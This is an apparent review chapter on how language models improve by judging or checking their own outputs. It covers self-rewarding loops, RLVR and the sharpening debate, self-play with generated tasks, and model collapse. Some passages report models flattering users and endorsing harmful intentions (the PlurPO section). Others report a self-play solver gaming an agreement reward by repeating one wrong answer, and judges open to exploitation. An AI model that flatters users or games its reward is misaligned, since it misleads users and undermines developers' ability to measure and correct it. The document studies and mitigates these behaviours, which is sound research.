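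Different judging methods make partly different mistakes, so combining them helps somewhat. For Qwen-2 72B, no single method gave a gap above 2.5 points, but keeping only the answers that passed all three gave a gap of 3.7 points.

We probably can't infer much about current models from this study's exact figures. The base models date from 2023 and 2024, wrote at most 512 tokens per answer, and had none of the later training in long reasoning. Larger models had larger relative gaps, so current models might gain more from a single round. A 4-by-4 Sudoku is also no longer a fair test. The bound still applies because it is arithmetic. The early plateau may also carry over, since models that differed tenfold in size reached it equally fast, but this is an extrapolation. The plain self-rewarding loop in the Meta-Rewarding experiments behaved similarly, gaining only 0.6 points in its fourth round.

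### An exponential approach to a limit

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe the plateau with two equations. They call the model a solver when it simply answers and a verifier when it selects one of several answers. U_s is the solver's uncertainty, meaning the average negative log probability of an answer it samples. U_v is the same quantity for the selected answer. Lower values are supposed to mean greater ability, and G = U_s − U_v is the gap between the two roles. The model assumes that the gap drives both kinds of improvement:

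dU_s/dt = −α(kG − b)

dU_v/dt = −β(kG − b)

Here t is training time in epochs, each of which is a round of sampling, selecting and fine-tuning. The constants α, β, k and b are fitted to the data, with α greater than β because the solver improves faster. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives dG/dt = −(α − β)(kG − b), and its solution is

G(t) = b/k + (G₀ − b/k) · e^(−k(α − β)t)

where G₀ is the gap at the start. The gap shrinks exponentially towards b/k, and over the whole of training the solver's uncertainty falls by

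α/(α − β) · (G₀ − b/k)

With a starting gap of 10 and b = 0, the solver's uncertainty falls by 10 if the verifier never improves (β = 0), just enough to catch up. If the verifier improves half as fast as the solver, the solver's uncertainty falls by 20. The judge is trained so that it keeps improving, which lets the solver improve further. If k(α − β) is 0.5, the gap shrinks by 39% each epoch, and 8% of the original gap remains after five.

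For Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, exponential curves explained more than 90% of the variation in the measured uncertainties over ten epochs. A developer could therefore fit a curve to the first few epochs and estimate how much more training is worthwhile.

The model is less convincing as an explanation. Many processes that level off look exponential, and Sun and colleagues say they borrowed the form of the equations from physics instead of deriving it from how networks learn. The equations also imply that a solver that starts out worse can end up better. For example, when b = 0 and β is half of α, two models might both have verifiers that start at an uncertainty of 50, with solvers that start at 60 and 70. The first solver would end at 40 and the second at 30. That is hard to believe unless the constants differ from model to model.

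Reduced uncertainty is also a weak measure of ability. The selection step discards answers the model graded poorly, then keeps the most probable of the rest, adjusting for length. Training on these answers is almost guaranteed to lower uncertainty, whether or not they are correct. But accuracy also rose by 13 to 26 points on the training questions, although the researchers did not show the models the correct answers.

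### Bringing in outside answers

In this framework, outside data raises the limit by improving the verifier, which widens the gap. To test this, Sun and colleagues replaced some of the self-selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model that scored 60.5% on MATH (competition problems) and 91.2% on GSM8K (grade-school problems). The last row of the table averages three schedules, which introduced the outside answers in the first epoch, evenly throughout, or in the eighth epoch.

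| | Phi-4-mini, MATH | Phi-4-mini, GSM8K | Llama 3.2 3B, MATH | Llama 3.2 3B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.3% | 73.4% | 36.0% | 63.1% |
| Self-improvement only | 45.1% | 88.5% | 49.2% | 88.7% |
| With outside answers | 46.2% | 88.6% | 52.5% | 87.9% |

Answers from DeepSeek-V3 helped on MATH, where it was far ahead of both models. On GSM8K, self-improvement had already brought both models close to DeepSeek-V3's level, and its answers made no clear difference. The limit had moved towards DeepSeek-V3's ability, so a developer who gets past the plateau this way is again training on demonstrations, which now come from another model.

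The theory's prediction that the timing of the outside data hardly matters is only roughly right. In three of the four cases, the three schedules ended within half a point to one point of each other. But for Llama on MATH, the early schedule beat the late one by 2.2 points, about two-thirds of the 3.4 points that the outside data added on average.

### Facts a model recognises but can't recall

Davidson and colleagues give reasons to think self-judgement may be useful for some facts, even though Song's trivia result suggests it is useless for facts in general. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and fine-tuned eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on ten paraphrases of each. At every stage, they asked each model to state the fact and to judge whether a proposed answer was right.

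All the models learned to recognise a fact before they could state it, but with enough training most of them could do both equally well. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to state the original ones collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and settled at a higher level. A model may therefore hold many facts that it learned too briefly, or too long ago, to recall.

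Larger commercial models showed the same pattern. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 for share-index prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models could neither state nor recognise the most obscure facts and could do both with the best known. They recognised the facts in between more reliably than they recalled them. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time, accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. More reasoning effort did not meaningfully change how often it could state the facts.

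Those rates probably don't apply to the model's own answers. If they did, filtering would raise accuracy from 50% to 87%, a gap of 37 points. But the researchers supplied the wrong scores, whereas a self-judging model has to reject scores it has just produced and presumably finds plausible. It may also recognise the right score mainly in games where it could already recall it. Song and colleagues had models judge their own answers and found almost no gap. Davidson and colleagues did not test a self-improvement loop, so the size of the gap for half-learned facts remains unknown.

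A model that judges its own outputs could also reward an outdated answer as readily as the current one. When the training data switched to a new answer for an invented fact, the models started giving the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct.

### Judging work that nobody can check

Maths and trivia questions have right answers even if the judge doesn't know them, but much of what people want from a better-than-human model has no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can choose the better of two research proposals on AI safety, a task where the only available standard is the opinion of experienced people.

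Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote 135 proposals. Ten safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Other researchers agreed with their initial opinions only 53% of the time, little better than chance. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals on which one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart out of five. Other researchers agreed with these choices an estimated 77% of the time.

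The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time. The others scored between about 41% and the mid-fifties, which is close to chance given a margin of error of roughly ten points. More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both scored near chance, although they were among the leading models on general tests of agentic tasks.

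Self-rewarding loops compare answers to the same prompt, and Fable 5 may be much worse at judging such pairs. It was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same set-up, it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that answered the same prompt. Eighteen pairs is a very small sample, but the low accuracy has a plausible cause. The models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal addressed the prompt, despite instructions not to, and removing the prompt raised their accuracy on these pairs by 17 points.

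The benchmark measures agreement with ten researchers, not whether their favourite proposals would lead to better research. A model with better judgement than theirs would lose points whenever it disagreed with them. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* also objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that Fable 5 used few tokens and had no web search, so neither gave a considered opinion. Even so, these results don't suggest that a loop could safely rely on these models to rank research ideas.

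Models do much better when some of the feedback comes from real experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models fixed research problems and had them design experiments, see the results and try again. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing for its experiments as the best human expert on each task to reach the same score, though the estimate is imprecise because there were only eight tasks. The two benchmarks don't contradict each other, because choosing the next experiment after seeing the last result is a different skill from ranking two untested proposals.

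### Using self-judgement to reduce flattery

Self-judgement can still be useful where a model has learned something that its usual answers don't reflect. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used it to stop models from taking the user's side in personal conflicts. Human ratings are a poor guide here, because users rate flattering models more highly and trust them more.

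Suppose a user asks whether it is all right to have an AI write their reviews of other researchers' papers. The method, PlurPO, works like this:

1. A frozen copy of the model lists other people whom the decision affects, such as the papers' authors, and keeps the most relevant.
2. The model being trained writes ten answers. Some are ordinary, some take the viewpoint of one of those people, and some follow a retelling of the situation from another person's side.
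3. The frozen copy decides whether each answer endorses the user's action or pushes back, and whether each affected person, including the user, would accept that response.
4. An answer that everyone accepts is preferred to one that somebody vetoes.
5. The researchers train the model on these pairs, using DPO with an extra term that raises the probability of the preferred answer, and repeat the process.

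They tested PlurPO on models from four families. The first two rows below are averages over them.

| Measure | Before | After | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement of a stated intention to cause harm | 34.4% | 3.4% | 0% |
| Difference from people's endorsement rate on general advice (points) | 17.8 | 8.0 | 0 |
| Siding with a user whom online readers judged to be in the wrong | 75.0% | 34.1% | 0% |
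| Siding with both parties when each tells their own side | 62.9% | 26.6% | 0% |

In the second step, the researchers prompt the model to write answers it would rarely give by itself. It nearly always endorses the user, so the judge would otherwise have nothing else to choose. In the third step, they ask the judge how a particular person would react, because asking which answer is best might bring out the same flattery. The model can apparently predict that reaction even though its ordinary advice ignores the person.

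The judge needed no human labels, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues still used human responses to set the target. They tuned the method's prompts and settings until the model endorsed users about as often as people do on a separate set of questions. Without that reference, a loop that rewards disagreeing with users could easily make the model disagree too often. As a strange side effect of the training, some models began to answer as if they were one of the people in the story, describing their own hurt feelings. The researchers needed another round of self-judged training to stop this.

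## Ranking by an automatic checker, and whether the loop creates new abilities

When a program can check a task's result, developers can use that program as the judge and leave the rest of the loop unchanged. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) when the training step is online reinforcement learning. A checker can settle some questions that people and models get wrong. For example, if a message to a landlord cites clause 14 of the lease, a text search can show whether that clause exists, however convincing the message sounds, although no program can decide whether the message is tactful.

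A reward model becomes less accurate as the policy changes, but a checker applies the same rule to every output and needs no new labels between rounds. The checker usually returns only pass or fail, so two wrong answers get the same score even if one was nearly right.

How reliably a pass indicates correct work depends on the checker. The simplest checkers compare the final answer with a stored one and ignore the reasoning. On a question with four options, a model that reasons correctly 40% of the time and otherwise guesses at random is right 55% of the time, and 27% of its passing answers are lucky guesses. A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and can miss errors on others, as it did for the tangled programs in the study by Wen and colleagues. A proof checker verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. It rejects invalid proofs, but people still have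 to check that the formal statement means what they intended.

### Preferring right answers to wrong ones

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, applied the preference loop to problems with known answers. They started from Llama 2-Chat 70B, and each round worked like this:

1. The current model writes 20 or 30 solutions to every training problem, each with its reasoning and a final answer.
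2. A program compares the final answers with the stored ones and sorts the solutions into right and wrong.
3. The researchers pair right solutions with wrong ones for the same problem, using 10 to 20 pairs per problem.
4. They train the model on the pairs, with the model from the start of the round as the reference.

The loss adds one term to DPO:

L = L_DPO − α · log π(y₁ | x) / |y₁|

Here y₁ is the right solution, |y₁| is its length in tokens, and α is the weight of the new term. DPO tends to lower the probabilities of both the right and wrong solutions, and the new term counters this by rewarding the model for making the right one more probable. On GSM8K, accuracy after one round was 73.1% with the new term and 61.8% without it.

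| Benchmark | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 55.6% | 73.1% | 78.0% | 81.1% | 81.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 77.8% | 84.8% | 86.2% | 86.7% | – |
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.5% | 17.7% | 19.9% | 20.8% | – |

Fine-tuning the same model on GSM8K's human-written solutions brought it to only 63.5%, probably because its own correct reasoning was easier for it to reproduce. The gap doesn't show that the loop took the model past the people who wrote those solutions, since the benchmark treats their answers as correct and so scores them at 100%. Pang and colleagues also added the human solutions to the set of correct ones on GSM8K, so that every problem had at least one correct solution. ARC-Challenge came with no human reasoning, and accuracy there still rose by nine points.

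The wrong solutions were useful too. Fine-tuning only on the right solutions from the first round reached 65.2%, and it made both right and wrong solutions more probable. A second round helped more than extra data did. One round with twice as many pairs reached 74.8%, while two ordinary rounds reached 78.0%.

The gains on GSM8K shrank from 17.5 points in the first round to 0.5 in the fourth. Pang and colleagues used the same problems in every round, and a problem produces no pairs once the model always gets it right. On ARC-Challenge, the number of pairs fell from about 20,000 in the first round to 11,000 in the second and 5,000 in the third. On MATH, the model still failed four problems in five, so a lack of wrong answers can't explain the plateau. Right answers were probably scarce. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, only 18% of batches of 20 answers will contain a right one.

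### Getting more out of solved problems

Online reinforcement learning also stalls on problems that a model has mastered. If the model passes with probability p, the standard deviation of a pass-or-fail reward is √(p(1 − p)), and the size of the training update grows with it. The standard deviation is 0.5 when the model passes half the time, but only 0.22 at 95% and 0.10 at 99%. At 95%, there is a 44% chance that all 16 attempts in a group succeed, in which case the model learns nothing from that problem.

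Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) got around this in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* by starting the model partway through a failed attempt. They took problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved in 121 to 127 of 128 attempts, and found a failed attempt at each. They cut each failed attempt off at the point from which the model would recover about half the time, and trained the model to continue from there.

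Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.6% to 44.5%. Ordinary training on the same problems reached 40.7%, and training on an equal number of new, harder problems reached 44.0%. When progress stopped, training on a second set of failures from the updated model brought further gains. At least some plateaus are therefore due to a shortage of useful problems, not a limit on what the model can learn. As a side effect, the trained model benefited slightly less from a correct starting point.

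### The case that training only sharpens

Researchers disagree about whether such training gives a model new abilities or only makes it more likely to use those it has. On the second view, known as sharpening, training concentrates probability on answers the model could already sample.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, developed a theory of how a model can improve by rewarding itself without outside feedback. Such a model cannot gain new information, but it can still improve because finding the most probable answer may take far more computation than calculating the probability of a given answer. Across seven models and six tasks, picking the most probable of 50 samples often beat the usual shortcut of choosing the most probable token at each step.

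This theory does not settle what happens with a checker, because every verdict from the checker is information from outside the model. Huang and colleagues found that, even with self-reward, reinforcement learning that deliberately explores can succeed without the coverage that the theory otherwise requires.

The best-known evidence for sharpening under a checker comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared the pass@k of open models before and after RLVR on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the original version of a 32-billion-parameter model was about nine points ahead of the trained version at k = 128.

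In a separate run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, the trained model solved almost no problems that the original model could not. The original model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, though this was tested on only two problems.

Unlike the loop, distillation extended what the model could solve in this comparison. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, beat its original version at every k.

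### What pass@k can prove

If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts before training, it can already produce the solution. But the model may still be useless in practice for that problem to someone who can make only ten attempts and has no checker.

A correct final answer is weaker evidence than a correct solution. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind rare successes. For 24 of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that the original model solved, at least one solution was valid. The same was true for five of six AIME problems, excluding one unclear case. Lucky guesses explain little of the result. The same pattern also appeared in programming tasks, where it is nearly impossible to pass a full test suite by guessing.

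Failure is harder to interpret, because no number of failed attempts can prove that the true success rate is zero. As a rule of thumb, if n attempts all fail, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n, which is 2.3% for 128 attempts and 0.3% for 1,024. Calling an ability "new" can therefore only mean that the original model had no realistic chance of producing a solution within a stated number of attempts.

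*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how sharpening can produce an ability that is new in this sense. If a model gets each step of a five-step problem right 30% of the time, and errors are independent, it solves the whole problem 0.3⁵, or 0.24%, of the time. There is a 73% chance that 128 attempts will all fail. If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the model solves the problem 17% of the time, and there is a 95% chance that at least one of 16 attempts will succeed.

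Wang and colleagues tested this by training models only on single operations in four invented algebraic systems, then giving them problems with two to five operations. The product of a model's success rates on the separate steps predicted its success on whole problems, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.96. They count the result as a new capability. Yue and colleagues could describe the same change as more efficient sampling, so the dispute is partly about terminology.

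### Problems that only the trained model solves

Other results are harder to explain as better sampling. *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported that, after prolonged reinforcement learning, a model solved problems that the original model had failed even with extensive sampling. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), the clearest gains were on puzzles made of letters in a grid, where the original model did poorly. The paper also points out that training data as large and varied as ProRL's make it difficult to tell how a model acquired a new strategy.

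For a narrower test, Sun and colleagues invented a programming language based on a 2010 puzzle game about sorting robots, so that no model could have seen solutions in it. On one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter model solved nothing in 128 attempts per problem. If that holds for all 100 test problems, the average success rate was probably below 0.03%.

Training with a pass-or-fail reward produced no improvement because no attempt passed. Sun and colleagues then rewarded the model for the share of tests that each program passed. Progress soon stopped, with complete solutions still below 1%, but the model had improved enough for them to switch to the pass-or-fail reward. The success rate barely changed for about 450 more steps, then jumped, and the final model solved the whole family of problems. It also handled harder and recombined versions of a different set of problems it had trained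 on, but did much worse when a problem called for an unfamiliar kind of solution.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, controlled the initial training as well. They trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of symbols one rule at a time, then rewarded it for reducing long strings to a single target symbol within 256 tokens. Reducing the hardest strings one rule at a time would have exceeded that limit, so the model had to find valid shortcuts. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", the model can turn "bae" into "a" in one step.

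Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 hardest problems in 1,024 attempts each, but afterwards it reliably solved such problems within 16 attempts. At first it mostly got better at applying single rules. Combined steps became common later, and the model reused them on new problems. Fine-tuning only on the model's correct solutions improved it faster than reinforcement learning at first, but the gains levelled off. Those solutions sometimes contained invalid steps that didn't affect the final answer, and fine-tuning taught the model to copy these steps. Reinforcement learning also compared each success with failures on the same problem, which discouraged steps that were more common in failures.

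Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B, an ordinary pre-trained model, when they trained it to simplify logic circuits. The trained model often produced compressed solutions within 16 attempts that the original model rarely produced in 1,024 attempts. Some of the shortcuts carried over to a type of problem that training had never required.

### Looking inside the models

Measurements of what changes inside a model during training have not settled the dispute. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of training on GSM8K. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%, so the narrowing that Yue and colleagues reported is not inevitable, although the pass@256 increase amounts to three of 128 problems. Bangera and Gupta also planted errors in solutions and tested how easily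 a simple classifier could detect them from the model's internal activity, but the classifier's accuracy showed no clear trend. They conclude that training did not change how the model reasons, but performance improved so little that there may have been little change to find.

Two other studies point in opposite directions. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) found that weights change almost linearly during training, and treats this as support for sharpening. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training but a clear link by the end. Almost linear weight change is compatible with new abilities, because steady improvement on single steps can produce a sudden jump in performance on long problems.

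The experiments suggest that whether a model gains new abilities depends on how developers train it. Yue and colleagues studied ordinary training runs from early 2025, which mostly made existing solutions more likely. Models acquired new procedures when training ran for longer, gave partial credit, or included easier problems that led up to the hard ones, though they still built on skills they already had. Making existing solutions more likely may still take a model past the data ceiling, because a solution that it writes once in a million attempts may be better than any demonstration.

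### Models that write their own problems

A checker removes the need for human judges, but someone still has to supply the problems. In self-play with generated tasks, the model supplies them. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) describes two well-known examples, Absolute Zero and R-Zero. Both start from a base model and use no human-written tasks. A proposer learns to set problems at the limit of what a solver can do, and the two improve together.

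In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) studied why such training often breaks down. They used one 4-billion-parameter model as both proposer and solver. The proposer writes a Python program and an input, and the solver predicts the output. The proposer gets a higher reward when the solver fails. The solver is rewarded either for predicting the true output or for agreeing with its other 15 answers to the same problem, which can be checked without knowing the true output.

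The researchers also ran the experiment with and without a filter that admitted a problem to training only if its program ran successfully and gave the same output twice. They repeated the experiment in a tiny arithmetic language in which every valid expression has exactly one answer. In the table, the proposer's reference is the answer used to measure how hard the proposer's problem was.

| Filter | Solver's reward | Proposer's reference | Python accuracy | Arithmetic accuracy |
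|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 14% | 53% |
| On | True output | True output | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | True output | 67% | 63% |
| On | Agreement | Proposer's claim | 67% | 60% |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | True output | Proposer's claim | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Agreement | True output | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Agreement | Proposer's claim | 0.7% | 18% |

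Training stayed stable under every reward tested when the filter was on, but no reward prevented collapse in Python without it. Rewarding true outputs failed because the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on chance or on details of the computer, so the solver had no stable answer to learn. Rewarding agreement failed because the solver could earn the full reward by giving the same wrong answer 16 times.

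The arithmetic results limit this conclusion. Without the filter, solvers rewarded for the true output stayed near their starting accuracy on arithmetic, because the language itself ruled out ambiguous problems. The filter also runs every program, so even the runs that rewarded agreement relied on an outside check. Those runs show that a checker can be enough when it controls only which problems the model sees.

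Letting a few bad programs through the filter did damage that was easy to miss. When the filter admitted 5% of them, the gap between the solver's agreement and its actual accuracy in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy barely moved. Accuracy on the Python task was still 65% when the filter admitted 20% of bad programs, but fell to 0.4% when it admitted 40%. Even then, an average over several benchmarks remained slightly above its starting level, so a developer who watched only the average would not have noticed the collapse.

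Even with a perfect filter, the model eventually ran out of useful problems. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs entered the training pool, and progress stopped once the solver had exhausted the older problems. Loosening the filter did not help.

Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, report a similar plateau when models train on answers they have labelled themselves. By the third round, average accuracy on mathematics had risen from 37.1% to 40.3% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 45.3% to 50.6% for a 7-billion-parameter one. Further rounds helped little or made the models worse. This is a position paper with small experiments, so it does not show that gains generally stop after the third round.

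Yu and colleagues also measured the variety of the tasks that models write, using a score that estimates how many distinct kinds of task a set contains. Without examples, DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 11.1. A pool of 175 example tasks scored 20.0, and prompting a model with the whole pool raised its score to 29.1. Some outside examples can therefore broaden what a model practises, though the researchers did not test whether the added variety improved training.

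### Which signals support improvement

Chen, Wang and Qu surveyed 1,250 papers on self-improving AI and ordered the signals that such systems learn from by reliability:

| Signal | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | Proof checker | Covers few tasks |
| Results of running something | Test suite | Can miss errors |
| Learned judge | Reward model, language model as judge | Limited by the judge's competence, and open to exploitation |
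| The model's own confidence | Agreement among its answers | Rewards confident mistakes |

They found that systems with more reliable signals tend to improve more, but describe this as "a qualitative pattern", "not a measured law". Differences between tasks may explain some of the pattern, because proof checkers work on mathematics while learned judges mostly grade open-ended writing.

Signals on the same level also vary a lot in reliability. Yu and colleagues tested judges on 150 pairs designed to mislead them with length, formatting or tone. Giving DeepSeek-V3.2 a written list of criteria raised its accuracy from 36% to 75%. Even a reliable signal does not guarantee stable training. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Lin in which models trained on code with a pass-or-fail check improved and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes to near zero. Penalties for moving away from the earlier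 model did not prevent the collapse.

### New mathematical results and the limit of demonstrations

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

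These results were new, so the models had no demonstrations of them to copy. Existing demonstrations therefore do not limit the best work that a model can contribute to. The results are weaker evidence that models can pass the highest version of the ceiling, the best that a person could produce, because people might eventually have found the same results.

Some of the success is also due to the search rather than the model. Chen, Wang and Qu cite controlled studies in which success depended heavily on the software around the model, such as how it divided its budget between many quick candidates and fewer, more thorough ones.

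A finished proof doesn't show how much of the model's ability came from the human mathematics in its initial training, from reinforcement learning with a checker, or from search and human guidance during the work. The training experiments described here used open models with at most 70 billion parameters, mostly on school mathematics, competition problems and puzzles. The new mathematical results therefore do not refute Yue and colleagues, whose experiments could not have ruled out such discoveries.

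The length of the proof suggests that checking mattered while Claude was writing it, whether or not it also mattered in training. If each of 17 million lines had a one-in-a-million chance of containing an error, and nobody could correct errors along the way, an attempt would succeed about four times in 100 million. Lean reports where a proof fails, so a model can repair the faulty step and keep the rest.

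## How the model's outputs drift over many rounds

Judges, whether people, models or checkers, usually score one output at a time. Over many rounds, a model's outputs can change as a group in ways you can't see from any single score. Researchers often call this "collapse", a word that covers at least three different changes.

### Three kinds of drift

Repeated retraining can eliminate rare outputs through chance in sampling, even when no judge ranks them. Suppose 1% of a model's messages to landlords ask for a reply by text because the tenant is deaf. A new model trains on 100 messages sampled from the old one. The sample contains no such message 37% of the time, and a model that copies the sample exactly will then never write one. After five generations of copying, the chance that these messages have disappeared is about 73%. Researchers usually detect such losses by testing how well the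 model predicts human text it has not seen.

Repeated training can reduce variety among equally good outputs. Suppose brief and friendly messages work equally well and the model writes each kind half the time, but the reward model scores brief ones 0.1 higher. With β = 0.1 and the latest model as the reference in each round, the share of brief messages rises to 73% after one round, 88% after two and 95% after three. Average quality stays the same, so a quality score can't show the change. Researchers measure variety by sampling many answers to one prompt and comparing their wording or meaning.

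Repeated training can amplify a habit nobody asked for. Suppose 2% of messages open with a joke, and judges prefer the version with the joke 55% of the time. With the same settings, the share with a joke rises to 13%, then 53%, then 89%. The jokes may all be different, so measured variety could even increase. To detect the habit, someone has to know to count jokes in the outputs of successive models.

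### Training on unselected outputs

The best-known work on drift concerns models trained on earlier models' outputs, with no judge to rank those outputs. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes early model collapse, in which rare outputs disappear, from late collapse, in which the outputs converge on a narrow range that barely resembles the original data. Sampling error is the main cause, and each generation adds further errors from imperfect training and from limits on what a network can represent.

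If each generation fits a normal distribution to a fixed number of samples from the previous one, the variance provably shrinks to zero eventually. The shrinkage can be slow. With 100 samples per generation, we calculate that the standard deviation typically takes about 140 generations to halve.

Their language experiment used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. The model read each block of 64 tokens and generated the next 64, and these continuations became the next generation's training data. Later generations produced more text that the first model assigned high probability to, but also some that it would almost never have produced. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the first model continued with architecture, while generation five wrote about something translated into more than 100 languages. Performance declined only slightly when the researchers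 kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation's training set.

Two details make the result harder to interpret. The models generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so leaves out rare ones even before any retraining. The runs with original data also trained for ten passes, while the others trained for five, so the original data may not explain the whole difference.

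Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers rarely throw away their old data. They compared two approaches, replacing the data in each generation and adding new outputs to all the earlier data. The table gives the exact test error for linear regression as a multiple of the first model's error.

| Generation | Latest outputs only, same amount each time | Latest outputs only, growing amount | Original data plus all outputs so far |
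|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100.0 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

When data accumulate, generation i supplies only 1/i of the dataset, so its noise adds 1/i² to the squared error. These terms sum to at most π²/6, or about 1.64. In the middle column, a larger dataset slows the growth in error but does not stop it if the original data are gone.

The same pattern appeared in language models of 9 to 125 million parameters, which the researchers trained from scratch on simple children's stories. Test loss rose when they replaced the data and stayed level or fell when they accumulated it. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "original" stories, so what mattered was keeping a fixed source, and not that people wrote it.)

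Rare outputs can disappear even when error stays bounded. In a test on face images, the models trained on accumulated data still varied features such as gender but no longer seemed to generate glasses and accessories. Error also rose slowly in that test.

Other results set stricter limits. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that collapse is unavoidable when a simplified language model is trained only on synthetic data, and estimates how much synthetic data a mixture can contain without causing collapse. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt a model's progress. This is compatible with the accumulation result, because an error can stay bounded without shrinking. Gerstgrasser and colleagues point out that researchers disagree partly because they define collapse differently.

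None of these results transfers directly to preference training, where a judge decides which outputs the next model learns from. Gerstgrasser and colleagues left the kind of human filtering used in RLHF to future work.

### What selection changes

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, add user selection to retraining. In their example, an image generator offers a user four pictures, the user keeps one, and the next model trains on the pictures that users kept. In general, the model draws K samples and the user picks sample x with a probability proportional to e^(r(x)), where r is the user's reward. For K = 2, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

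As K grows, each round approaches the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective with β = 1 and the latest model as the reference. Selecting and copying therefore has the same effect as maximising a reward, without calculating one or training on the rejected pictures. With a finite K, no output's probability can grow by more than a factor of K in a round, so a small K slows the drift.

Ferbach and colleagues also proved that each round raises the average of e^r by at least

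((K − 1)/K) · Var(e^r) / e^(r\*)

where r\* is the highest reward the starting model can reach. The guaranteed gain is proportional to the variance of e^r, so a model whose outputs differ widely in reward improves quickly. But selection also removes those differences. Over many rounds the average approaches its maximum, the variance falls to zero, and improvement stops.

The model ends up producing only the highest-reward outputs that it could already produce at the start. In theory, outputs that tie exactly for the highest reward keep their original proportions relative to each other, so selection alone does not reduce variety among them. In practice, exact ties are rare, and a finite sample can lose some of the tied outputs by chance, as in the copying experiments.

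The proof assumes that the reward never changes, that users choose according to the formula, and that each new model fits the selected data perfectly. The model converges to the final distribution only if the starting model gives the best outputs a nonzero probability. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) relaxes the first assumption by letting people's tastes change along with the model. Preferences can then drift too, which is a risk in addition to the loss of diversity.

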